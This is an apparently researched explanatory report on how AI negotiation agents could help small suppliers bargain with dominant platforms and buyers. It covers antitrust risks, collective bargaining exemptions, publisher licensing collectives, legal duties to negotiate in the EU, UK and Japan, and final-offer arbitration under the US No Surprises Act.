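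An agent could at least solve the problem of who goes first. Each owner could authorise it to withdraw their lamps only if the makers of half the platform's lamps did the same, and it could then remove every listing at once. Any owner could still restore a listing soon afterwards. To prevent this, the group might ask for a deposit of more than 3,000 for each month of the boycott, because a maker who returned early would earn 25 per lamp instead of 10. But a deposit would make the agreement look even more like a cartel. Amazon can also tell an agent to stop using its services, which would disable the software running the boycott.

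### How a shared agent can become an illegal hub

Competition law generally requires rivals to decide independently on their prices, their terms and whom they deal with. An agent that negotiates one price for 100 lamp makers openly breaks that rule. The makers could argue that they are only matching the platform's power, but Blair and Harrison (2012), in *Bilateral Monopoly*, call this a version of an argument US courts rejected long ago, that price fixing is lawful if the resulting prices are reasonable.

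In 2013, a US court found that Apple had organised an agreement among book publishers trying to escape Amazon's low e-book prices. The agreement raised e-book prices, and Amazon's dominance did not excuse it. The law review article *Bilateral Monopoly, Two-Sided Markets, and the E-Books Conspiracy* discusses the limits of countervailing power as a defence.

An arrangement can also be illegal even if the workshops never speak to each other. If a software company sells each workshop its own agent, and all the agents draw on the same private records and push for the same terms, the company may be the hub of an agreement between rivals.

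The US government made this kind of accusation against RealPage, the country's largest supplier of rent-setting software for apartment buildings. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage signed a separate contract with each landlord, collected private data such as new leases and renewal offers, and used it to recommend rents to competing landlords. The government alleged that RealPage and the landlords knew the software would align their prices, and quoted their phrase "a rising tide rises all ships".

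RealPage and the Department of Justice settled in November 2025. RealPage faces no financial penalty but must change its software and accept an outside monitor for three years, according to *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (Real Estate News, 2025). A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

Landlords are not the weaker side of their market, and the settlement binds only RealPage. Still, a company designing an agent for thousands of workshops might use the settlement's terms as a guide.

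| RealPage's obligation | Possible equivalent for a supplier's agent |
|---|---|
| With narrow exceptions, use no private data from competing properties to recommend a rent | Don't use what other workshops accepted to advise one workshop |
| Train models only on private data at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Learn from old, expired contracts |
| Let landlords reject any recommendation | Let the owner overrule the agent |
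| Let each landlord set the limits for accepting prices automatically | Let each owner set their own minimum price |

The Department of Justice bases these terms on the rental market, where most leases last 12 months. Wholesale contracts renewed each year might call for a similar delay. Freight rates go out of date much faster, so a trucker's agent would learn little about today's market from a year-old rate.

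These limits make it harder for suppliers to match a large buyer's experience. A retailer can train its agent on last week's negotiations because the records all belong to one company, but suppliers that pooled their records of the same negotiations could face an antitrust case.

The legal position is unsettled. The law firm Davis Polk notes that some courts treat shared pricing algorithms as automatically illegal, while others weigh the harm and benefits case by case. It has mattered in these cases whether the software used competitors' information.

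California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* describes such an algorithm as a method used by two or more people that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Payment terms would presumably count as commercial terms, so a shared agent couldn't avoid the law by negotiating only those. Morgan Lewis (2025) reports that legislators dropped an earlier plan to ban algorithms just for using private competitor data.

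The California law also forbids coercing others into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends, but it does not define coercion. This could conceivably help suppliers. A seller that loses the Buy Box for ignoring a price that Amazon's software calculated from rival offers might argue that Amazon coerced it, though it is unclear whether a court would agree.

Several other states have restricted only rent-setting software, so their laws would not apply to an agent that sells lamps. New York passed its law in October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie (2025). Connecticut's ban took effect in January 2026 and New Jersey's will take effect in July 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig.

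### Groups that may bargain together

Australia has made joint bargaining unusually easy. Its competition regulator, the ACCC, lets businesses with a turnover below A$10 million negotiate as a group with a customer or supplier. They send a one-page form to the regulator and to each company they want to negotiate with, and pay no fee. Legal protection starts automatically and lasts until June 2030. QLS Proctor, a magazine for Queensland lawyers, reports that the exemption covers more than 98% of Australian businesses.

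A group of suppliers may appoint a representative, such as an industry association, and software could perhaps do the same job. But the company the group wants to negotiate with may refuse to deal with it, and the exemption doesn't cover boycotts, which need separate permission.

In the lamp example, makers who can't withdraw together leave the platform's outside option at 25, so each still earns 12.5. They can gain only by saving on negotiating costs or finding a deal that helps both sides. The ACCC gives the example of seven dairy farmers who jointly offer a grocery chain milk for its local stores. If separate talks cost each farmer $2,000 and joint talks cost $3,000 in total, each saves about $1,570. But if an AI agent can negotiate for one farmer for $20, most of that saving disappears, and the exemption is less useful than it was in 2021.

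The ACCC expects little harm in this example because the group is small and the region has many other dairy farmers. The farmers therefore also have little bargaining power, because the chain could easily replace them. A group large enough to change the platform's outside option is much more likely to worry a competition authority.

The European Commission's 2022 guidelines cover self-employed people who have no employees and mainly sell their own labour. They may negotiate jointly over pay and conditions if they earn at least half of their work income from one customer, do the same work as a customer's employees, or work through a digital labour platform. The Commission also says it won't act against some other self-employed people who bargain jointly with much larger companies. It judges joint refusals to work case by case and accepts those that are necessary and proportionate to reaching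 an agreement.

An Uber driver in Paris could therefore join a bargaining group with a shared agent, but a workshop with three employees could not. Someone who buys lamps and resells them on Amazon could not join either, because the guidelines exclude people who merely resell goods.

US farmers have had a broader right since the Capper-Volstead Act of 1922, which lets them market their products together and agree on prices. Their cooperative must work for its members' mutual benefit. It must either give each member one vote or limit dividends to 8% a year, and it can't handle more produce from outsiders than from members. The Secretary of Agriculture can step in if it raises prices unduly. One vote per member would be a sensible rule for any shared agent, because large members could otherwise tell it to seek terms that suit only them. The Act covers only farmers, though, so it wouldn't protect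 the workshop that makes lamps.

### Publishers bargaining with AI companies

News publishers are testing collective bargaining with AI companies, powerful buyers that use publishers' articles to train models and answer questions. Many publishers are too small to get a deal. Copyright owners and AI companies had signed about 280 licences by April 2026, according to Jurcys and Fenwick, but Serena Dederding of Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency told a UK parliamentary committee that direct deals tend to be between large developers and large publishers.

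OpenAI appears to sign about one publisher per country, usually the largest, according to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. This pattern would make sense if each newspaper after the first adds little value. Suppose the first newspaper an AI company licenses in a small language is worth 10 to it, and each of four others adds 1. If each of the five bargains as though the company already had the other four, it can claim half of the 1 it adds, and together they get 2.5. If they bargain as a group, they could claim half of the total value of 14, or 7.

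Almost the whole Danish publishing industry negotiates through one organisation, DPCMO, founded in 2021. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets they show, though it still disagrees with Google about the price. Rønde (2026), in *A united Danish media industry takes OpenAI to court*, reports that OpenAI declined meaningful negotiations and then refused to meet a mediator whom the culture minister had appointed. Rønde runs DPCMO, so this is one side's account. Mediation depends on both sides taking part, unlike binding arbitration, in which an outsider can impose terms. DPCMO announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026.

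No Danish news organisation had a deal with OpenAI when the Reuters Institute reported on the talks, though many publishers elsewhere in Europe did. By negotiating together, the largest Danish publishers have so far given up whatever they might have earned from separate deals.

According to the Danish group, OpenAI had already used the articles without paying, so the group could not worsen OpenAI's outside option by withdrawing. Suppose a licence is worth 40 to an AI company, but the company can use the articles without one and expects this to cost it 4 in legal trouble. It won't pay more than 4, however many publishers negotiate together. If a court ruling raises the expected cost to 20, the publishers can ask for up to 20. The lawsuit may therefore strengthen the publishers' bargaining position more than another hundred members would.

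Lamp makers have an advantage over publishers, since a platform must get their lamps before it can sell them. Publishers' alternatives are also getting worse, because readers who get an answer from AI click on fewer articles. The Straits Times' *NYT, Economist among publishers joining coalition to curb unpaid AI use* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute finding that Google now sends publishers 33% fewer visitors worldwide.

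### A licence for thousands of websites

The Internet Licensing Collective, until recently called the RSL Collective, shows how easily software can gather members. A publisher adds a file to its website that lists the terms on which bots may use its content, and can use the same file to join the collective. Publishers can later remove particular content or opt out of a particular licence. The collective launched in September 2025 and had just over 50 partners that November. A year later, it represented more than 3,000 media brands, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *Yahoo Scout wird erster Kunde des Lizenzkollektivs ILC*. One partner can own many brands, so the growth is smaller than these figures suggest, but still fast.

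In November 2026 the collective announced its first paying customer, Yahoo, which will use members' content in its AI search engine, Scout. Guaglione (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model* that Yahoo pays a single revenue-linked fee for everything, and that publishers earn money based on how Scout uses their work. Publishers of any size can take part. The collective's co-founder declined to disclose the fee.

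Yahoo is a weak test of the collective's power because it joined as a member at the launch. *Arena Group, BuzzFeed, USA Today Co, Vox Media join RSL's AI content* (Guaglione, 2025) lists it among the early participants. A licence with a company that has refused to pay would be stronger evidence. Mather Economics, an analytics firm that works for publishers, estimates that collective licensing could bring publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue, but the figure comes from an economic model, and no contract yet supports it.

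Other groups cooperate without selling together. SPUR, which British news organisations founded in February 2026, writes common standards for licences, but each member makes its own deals. It now has more than 80 members, including the New York Times. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) counts about 20 licensing deals between OpenAI and publishers and a similar number of lawsuits against the company. In Britain, a separate non-profit group is building a store where AI companies can pay to use content from small and large publishers. Such schemes are new, and an EU survey from 2025, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, found them rare.

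Copyright owners have more legal room to sell together than lamp makers do. In 1979, the US Supreme Court held that a single licence for millions of songs was not automatically illegal price fixing, partly because no composer could offer such a licence alone and each remained free to sell separately. The Internet Licensing Collective's partnerships are also non-exclusive. This probably lowers the legal risk, but it weakens the collective's threat to withdraw, because an AI company that wants only the largest newspapers can still license from them directly.

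## Legal duties to negotiate with small suppliers

Denmark's publishers couldn't get OpenAI to meet a mediator because nothing obliged the company to do so. A small supplier's agent has the same problem, because it can easily ask a platform for better terms every week, but the platform's software can ignore the request just as easily. A law can make such requests harder to ignore by requiring the larger company to give reasons, discuss the price or accept a neutral party's decision.

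Suppose the platform offers the lamp's maker 70 and refuses to discuss it. The maker earns 10, the same as it could earn elsewhere. If the law requires the platform to negotiate and the maker has a bargaining weight of 0.3, the price rises to 71.5. If an arbitrator would settle any disagreement at about 72.5, neither side has much reason to accept a worse price, so even a poor bargainer earns about 12.5. But no arbitrator can push the price above 75, because the platform would then stock a rival lamp.

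| Law | Who must comply | Main duty | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Platform-to-Business Regulation | Platforms where businesses sell to consumers | Explain terms, rankings and suspensions | Complaint, mediation or court |
| UK groceries code | 14 large grocery retailers | Deal fairly and pay on time | An adjudicator can investigate and fine |
| Japan's revised subcontracting law | Companies that commission work from smaller firms | Discuss the price on request | The regulator steps in |
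| Australia's 2021 news code | Digital platforms the government names | Negotiate with news publishers | An arbitrator picks one side's offer |
| US No Surprises Act | Health insurers | Negotiate with doctors they have no contract with | An arbitrator picks one side's offer |

Only the EU regulation specifically protects marketplace sellers, and it doesn't require marketplaces to negotiate their fees. The other evidence comes from grocery suppliers, subcontractors, publishers and doctors.

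### Reasons and data in the EU

Under the Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, a platform must write its terms in plain language, give at least 15 days' notice of changes and disclose the main factors behind its search rankings. It must tell a seller why it has suspended a listing or an account. All but the smallest platforms must also run a complaints system and name mediators. National authorities and courts enforce these rules, and trade associations can sue.

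An agent can use this information even though the platform doesn't have to bargain. If the platform says it removed the lamp because the description was inaccurate, the agent can check the listing and, within minutes, correct it or contest the removal. If the platform gave only a vague reason such as "policy violation", the agent would have to guess what was wrong.

The Digital Markets Act also requires the largest platforms, including Amazon's marketplace, to give sellers free, continuous access to the data that their business on the platform generates. A seller can authorise someone else to receive this data, such as the company that runs its agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The Act's duty to offer businesses fair conditions of access covers app stores, search engines and social networks, but not marketplaces, where it could have given sellers grounds to challenge a fee.

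The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify digital law, would repeal the older regulation. Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* describes the repeals as consolidation, with most of the working rules moving into other laws, chiefly the Data Act. That law mainly governs access to data, so a duty to explain search rankings would fit it poorly. *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* (Göhsl, 2026) points out that the Digital Markets Act borrows some of its definitions from the regulation, so lawmakers would have to amend that act before repealing the regulation. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating the proposal in October 2026, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

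### Britain's groceries code and Amazon

Britain's Groceries Supply Code of Practice (GSCOP) regulates how the largest grocery retailers treat their direct suppliers. The Groceries Code Adjudicator's *Notice of investigation* (2025) lists the 14 retailers it covers, including Tesco, Aldi and Amazon. Amazon has had to follow the code since March 2022 for groceries sold on its website and in its Fresh and Whole Foods stores, according to its *Summary of the GSCOP Annual Compliance Report 2025*. The code protects firms that sell groceries wholesale to Amazon, but not its marketplace sellers.

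The code requires retailers to pay within a reasonable time after the invoice date. In June 2025 the Adjudicator began investigating whether Amazon had broken this requirement at any time since 2022. Asian Trader's *Grocery watchdog probes Amazon over suspected late payments to food suppliers* (2025) reports that supplier complaints prompted the investigation, and that Amazon could face a fine of up to 1% of its annual UK revenue. In 2026 the Adjudicator was still investigating and had not produced a report.

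A small jam maker that sells Amazon £500,000 of goods a year and borrows at 10% would lose about £4,100 a year if Amazon always paid 30 days late. Few owners would sue an important customer over that amount. But an agent can record when each invoice falls due and when Amazon pays it, and the owner can send the record to the Adjudicator anonymously. Similar records from several hundred suppliers would be much stronger evidence than one complaint.

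The code doesn't set prices, but the Adjudicator monitors how retailers handle suppliers' requests for price increases. He wrote in *Edition 44* of his newsletter that he was determined to make negotiations fair and would intervene where they weren't. The retailers have promised him that suppliers won't suffer for raising an issue. His office's *GCA publishes 2025/26 annual report* describes compliance as generally high, despite a small increase in suppliers facing problems.

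### Japan's duty to discuss the price

Japan's revised subcontracting law, the Proper Transactions Act, goes further. Since January 1, 2026, it has prohibited a large customer from fixing a smaller firm's pay without proper negotiation. According to Baker McKenzie's *Amendments to the Subcontract Act* (2025), a company breaks this rule if it sets the amount on its own after refusing to negotiate or failing to provide what is needed to negotiate. The law is meant to help small firms pass on rising costs. A customer must also pay within 60 days of receiving the goods or services, according to DLA Piper's *Major amendments to Japan Subcontract Act* (2025).

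The law used to identify large customers by their capital alone. It now also covers companies with more than 300 employees in manufacturing, or more than 100 in services, that commission work from firms below those sizes (Washinmura's *3 months since Chutekihou enforcement* (2026)). It also applies to companies that hire others to deliver their goods (One Asia Lawyers' *Amendments to the Subcontract Act* (2025)), so it can protect small trucking firms. A lamp maker would qualify if a retailer ordered lamps made to the retailer's design. The law would not apply if the retailer bought the maker's standard lamp or the maker sold it on a marketplace, because nobody would have commissioned any work.

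The Japan Fair Trade Commission enforces the law by publicly telling offenders to change their conduct. In March 2026 it found against an auto parts company that had made a manufacturer store documents and product samples for free. The contract plainly required the storage, but the commission still treated it as a violation of the older version of the law, according to Baker McKenzie's *Recent JFTC case clarifying the scope of the Proper Transactions Act* (2026). Similarly, a large customer probably can't avoid the new duty by adding a contract clause that waives suppliers' right to talks.

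### Can a chatbot satisfy the duty?

A duty like Japan's almost forces large companies to automate. Suppose 5,000 suppliers each use an AI agent to request talks with a manufacturer once a quarter. If each request takes $2,000 of staff time, the manufacturer would spend $40 million a year. If it used its own AI agent at $20 per negotiation, it would spend $400,000.

No regulator or court appears to have ruled on whether talks with a chatbot count as negotiation. Japan's law doesn't require a human negotiator or oblige the customer to agree to anything. But a chatbot that can neither change nor explain the price seems unlikely to satisfy the law.

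Suppose a workshop's material costs rise by 4 per lamp and it asks for 76.5 instead of 72.5. One company's chatbot repeats that 72.5 is final, which contributes nothing to the negotiation. Another company's chatbot explains that rival makers have raised their prices by only 1, asks for the workshop's steel invoices and offers 73.5. The second company has probably met its duty to negotiate, even though it offers only a quarter of the increase. A chatbot with no authority to change the price could still be acceptable if it passed the request to someone who answered before the company fixed the price.

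The law firm Miyake & Partners, in *Amendment of Subcontract Act* (2026), advises companies to respond to requests for price talks in good faith. DLA Piper interprets the law as forbidding any act that disregards the negotiation process. Neither source discusses software, but both positions weigh against using a chatbot solely to wear suppliers down.

American labour law has dealt with a similar problem by requiring employers to bargain with unions in good faith, though not to make concessions. In 1960 General Electric made its workers' union what it called a fair and firm offer and ran a publicity campaign saying it would not change its position. A federal appeals court held in 1969 that the company had not bargained in good faith. The judges objected to the approach as a whole, and a firm offer alone might have been lawful. Negotiation agents that concede little until the deadline are now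 called Boulware agents, after Lemuel Boulware, the executive behind the tactic.

Chatbots could make sham negotiation easier to prove. A human buyer who never intends to compromise leaves little evidence, but a company's software can record thousands of conversations. If the software conceded nothing in any of 5,000 talks, a regulator would have good evidence that the talks were a formality.

### How final-offer arbitration works

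A company with a legal duty to negotiate can still refuse a deal. Arbitration removes that option by letting an outsider decide. If the arbitrator can choose any price, both sides have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the arbitrator tends to split the difference, and the platform offers 60 for a lamp while the maker asks for 90. The price would be 75, but if the maker had asked for 100, it would have been 80.

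In final-offer arbitration, each side names one price and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. Suppose the arbitrator privately thinks a fair price is 72, the platform offers 70 and the maker asks for 75. The arbitrator picks 70 because it is closer to 72. If the maker had asked for 73, its offer would have been closer and it would have received 73 instead of 70.

Neither side knows exactly what the arbitrator thinks, so each weighs a better price against a lower chance of winning. Chartock and Whaley (2025), in *Arbitration and Negotiated Prices*, set out the standard model. If the arbitrator's idea of a fair price follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of its spread), the best offers are

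**μ − σ√(π/2) and μ + σ√(π/2)**

where √(π/2) is about 1.25. With an average of 72.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the platform offers 70 and the maker asks for 75. If arbitrators are more predictable and the standard deviation is 0.4, the offers are 72 and 73. The two sides are then so close that they might as well settle and save the arbitrator's fee.

An agent that has studied past decisions can estimate μ and σ, while a side without that information tends to ask for too much or too little. Published decisions therefore help small suppliers, who have few cases of their own to learn from.

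### Australia's code and the right to leave

Under Australia's 2021 news code, platforms such as Google and Meta could face this kind of arbitration if they didn't reach deals with publishers. The government never formally named a platform under the code, so no arbitrator decided a case. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) estimates that the threat alone led to about 36 agreements, one of which covered 24 smaller publishers.

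A platform could escape its obligations under Australia's news bargaining code by removing news from its service, as the Prime Minister's *Consultation on the News Bargaining Incentive now open* (2026) acknowledges. Removing news is the platform's alternative to a deal, like stocking a rival supplier's product, and it limits what any arbitrator can award.

Australia now charges large platforms more if they leave negotiations with news publishers without a deal. The News Bargaining Incentive, which took effect in August 2026, applies to large social media and search companies with more than A$250 million a year in Australian digital advertising revenue, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *News bargaining incentive*. They owe 2.75% of that revenue, and deals with publishers reduce the charge (IBFD's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* (2026)).

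A platform with A$1 billion of such revenue and no deals would owe A$27.5 million, which it can't deduct from its taxable profit. If it paid publishers the same amount as an ordinary business expense, the payment would cost it about A$19 million after the 30% company tax deduction. So the platform has a reason to make deals even before counting the law's offsets.

Platforms have much less reason to make deals with small publishers than with large ones. UTS expects the incentive mainly to help larger media companies, because a platform can offset its whole charge with a limited number of deals. An early draft would have let it do so with four. Parliament raised the number of deals required, but smaller publishers will still depend mostly on government grants and whatever money the charge collects. A supplier's agent gains little from such a law because the platform can choose which suppliers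 to make deals with.

### Millions of medical disputes

The United States has tested final-offer arbitration on a very large scale under the No Surprises Act, in force since 2022. Before the act, a patient at a hospital that had a contract with their insurer could get a large surprise bill from a doctor there who had no such contract. The act protects the patient and leaves the insurer and the doctor's side to settle the price. The insurers are large buyers rather than platforms, and the suppliers are doctors, hospitals and air ambulance firms, which the law calls providers.

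Blue Cross Blue Shield Healthcare Plan of Georgia's *Amended Complaint* (2025) sets out the procedure's tight deadlines. A provider who dislikes the insurer's first payment has 30 business days to ask for talks. Both sides then have 30 business days to negotiate, and if they don't reach an agreement, the provider has four business days to file for arbitration. The arbitrator picks one of the two final offers, and the loser pays the arbitrator's fee. The factors the arbitrator must consider include the insurer's median contracted rate for the same service.

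The government originally expected about 22,000 disputes a year between providers and insurers. They started 1,372,563 in the second half of 2025 alone, according to the *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* from CMS, which runs the system. Arbitrators decided 1,145,039 cases, and providers won about 85% of them, down from 88% in the first half of the year. The winning offer exceeded the median contracted rate in 87% of cases.

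Payouts rose from about $4.1 billion in 2024 to nearly $15 billion in 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited by Healthcare Dive (2026), this is more than six times what the same care would have cost under contract. Economists expect some of the difference to end up in insurance premiums.

### What mass filing explains

TeamHealth, SCP Health and HaloMD together started 38% of the disputes. The first two are medical staffing groups, while HaloMD files disputes for doctors and hospitals. HaloMD's share grew from 1% of claims in 2023 to 22% of disputes in the second quarter of 2025, according to *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* from Georgetown's Center on Health Insurance Reforms. The Georgia insurer alleges that automation and artificial intelligence allowed HaloMD to flood the system "at scale".

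Automation probably explains part of the rise in cases, but the staffing groups were heavy users before HaloMD grew, and anyone who wins 85% of cases has good reason to file more. No study has separated the effect of AI from the effects of ordinary billing software and the high win rate.

It's clearer that flooding doesn't explain the win rate. An insurer that misses a deadline or fails to pay a fee loses automatically, so a flood of cases could give providers easy wins. These default decisions made up 17% of the total, and providers won 90% of them. But providers also won 84% of contested cases, so without any defaults their overall win rate would have been only about one percentage point lower.

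Chartock and Whaley's basic model predicts that each side should win half the time. They think arbitrators' pay helps explain why the model fails. Arbitrators earn a fee per case, and providers file most cases, so an arbitrator who favours providers can expect more work. In November 2026 the government refused to recertify two arbitration firms amid criticism of arbitrators' impartiality (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS ousts 2 No Surprises arbiters as critics question impartiality*).

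Providers say that insurers lose because they offer too little. Suppose an insurer offers its median contracted rate of $100, a doctor asks for $250 and the arbitrator thinks $200 is fair. The doctor wins because $250 is closer to $200. If the insurer had offered $160, it would have won and paid $90 less. According to CMS, insurers often tie their offers to the contracted rate, which may explain some of their losses. A platform that used a fixed formula to set its final offers could make the same mistake.

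### The insurers' complaints

Insurers surveyed by two industry groups said that 39% of disputes didn't qualify for arbitration (DeFreitas, 2025, *No Surprises Act IDR Disputes*). Arbitrators found 19% ineligible in the second half of 2025. Insurers want fewer cases and arbitrators earn fees from them, so the true figure may lie in between.

Blue Cross Blue Shield of Texas' *Complaint* (2025) accuses HaloMD of filing more than 5,400 disputes under both federal and Texas law, although a dispute can qualify under only one. It also alleges that HaloMD won more than 34,000 awards in disputes it had started more than 50 days late. HaloMD takes a percentage of each award.

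Judges in California, Texas and Georgia dismissed insurers' suits against HaloMD in 2026. Becker's ASC's *No Surprises Act under attack by payers* (2026) reports that the Georgia judge wrote that it was "highly plausible to infer" that the insurer routinely made lowball offers to maximise its profits. The insurer plans to appeal. The judge's remark suggests that a court might view a company unfavourably if its first and final offers are always the same low number, though it is not a finding that the insurer broke its duty to negotiate.

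Insurers are now automating too. Zelis sells them AI software that handles disputes from negotiation onwards, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Zelis rolls out AI solution to help payers navigate No Surprises Act*. If both sides let software run the compulsory talks, the 30-day negotiation period could become a formality before arbitration.

### Would small suppliers win as often?

Many of the winners are not small. In each quarter of 2024, private equity-linked providers among the ten heaviest users started about half of the disputes over doctors' care, according to the Congressional Research Service's *No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR) Process Data Analysis*. HaloMD says it keeps small and rural practices open by helping them challenge insurers. That is plausible, since a single practice would struggle with the deadlines, but public figures don't show how much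 of the money these practices keep after HaloMD takes its cut.

Doctors also have an advantage over the lamp's maker because they have already treated the patient by the time the dispute starts, so the insurer can't refuse the service or find a cheaper one. A platform facing a high award can stop ordering lamps. Insurers have still found ways to push back. In more than a dozen states, Elevance, a large insurer, now cuts its payments to hospitals by 10% when they use doctors outside its network. A platform could similarly rank suppliers lower if they filed for arbitration, unless the law prevented it.

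Winning an award also doesn't guarantee payment. Providers accuse insurers of not paying awards they owe, and judges have held that the Act doesn't let courts force insurers to pay (Bloomberg Government's *Frustration in Surprise Billing Cases Ups Pressure for Overhaul*). A bill before Congress would raise the penalties for late payment.

The cost of arbitration would shut out most small claims. Arbitration firms collected about $1.3 billion in 2025 for 2.2 million decisions, or roughly $580 each. A provider who wins 85% of the time can expect to pay about $90 per case in arbitrators' fees, plus a fixed government charge, which a 2026 rule cut from $115 to $15. Filing is worthwhile if winning would bring in more than about $120 extra, half the threshold before the rule.

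A small supplier that won only half its cases would expect to pay about $305 per case, so it would need more than $610 at stake to make filing worthwhile. The lamp maker's overcharge of 600 a month would fall just short of that if it filed monthly, but a case covering a whole year would easily be worth filing. If each of Amazon's 500,000 active US sellers filed one case a year at the same price, the arbitrators would charge $290 million in total, and most of the sellers' complaints would be worth less than the fee.
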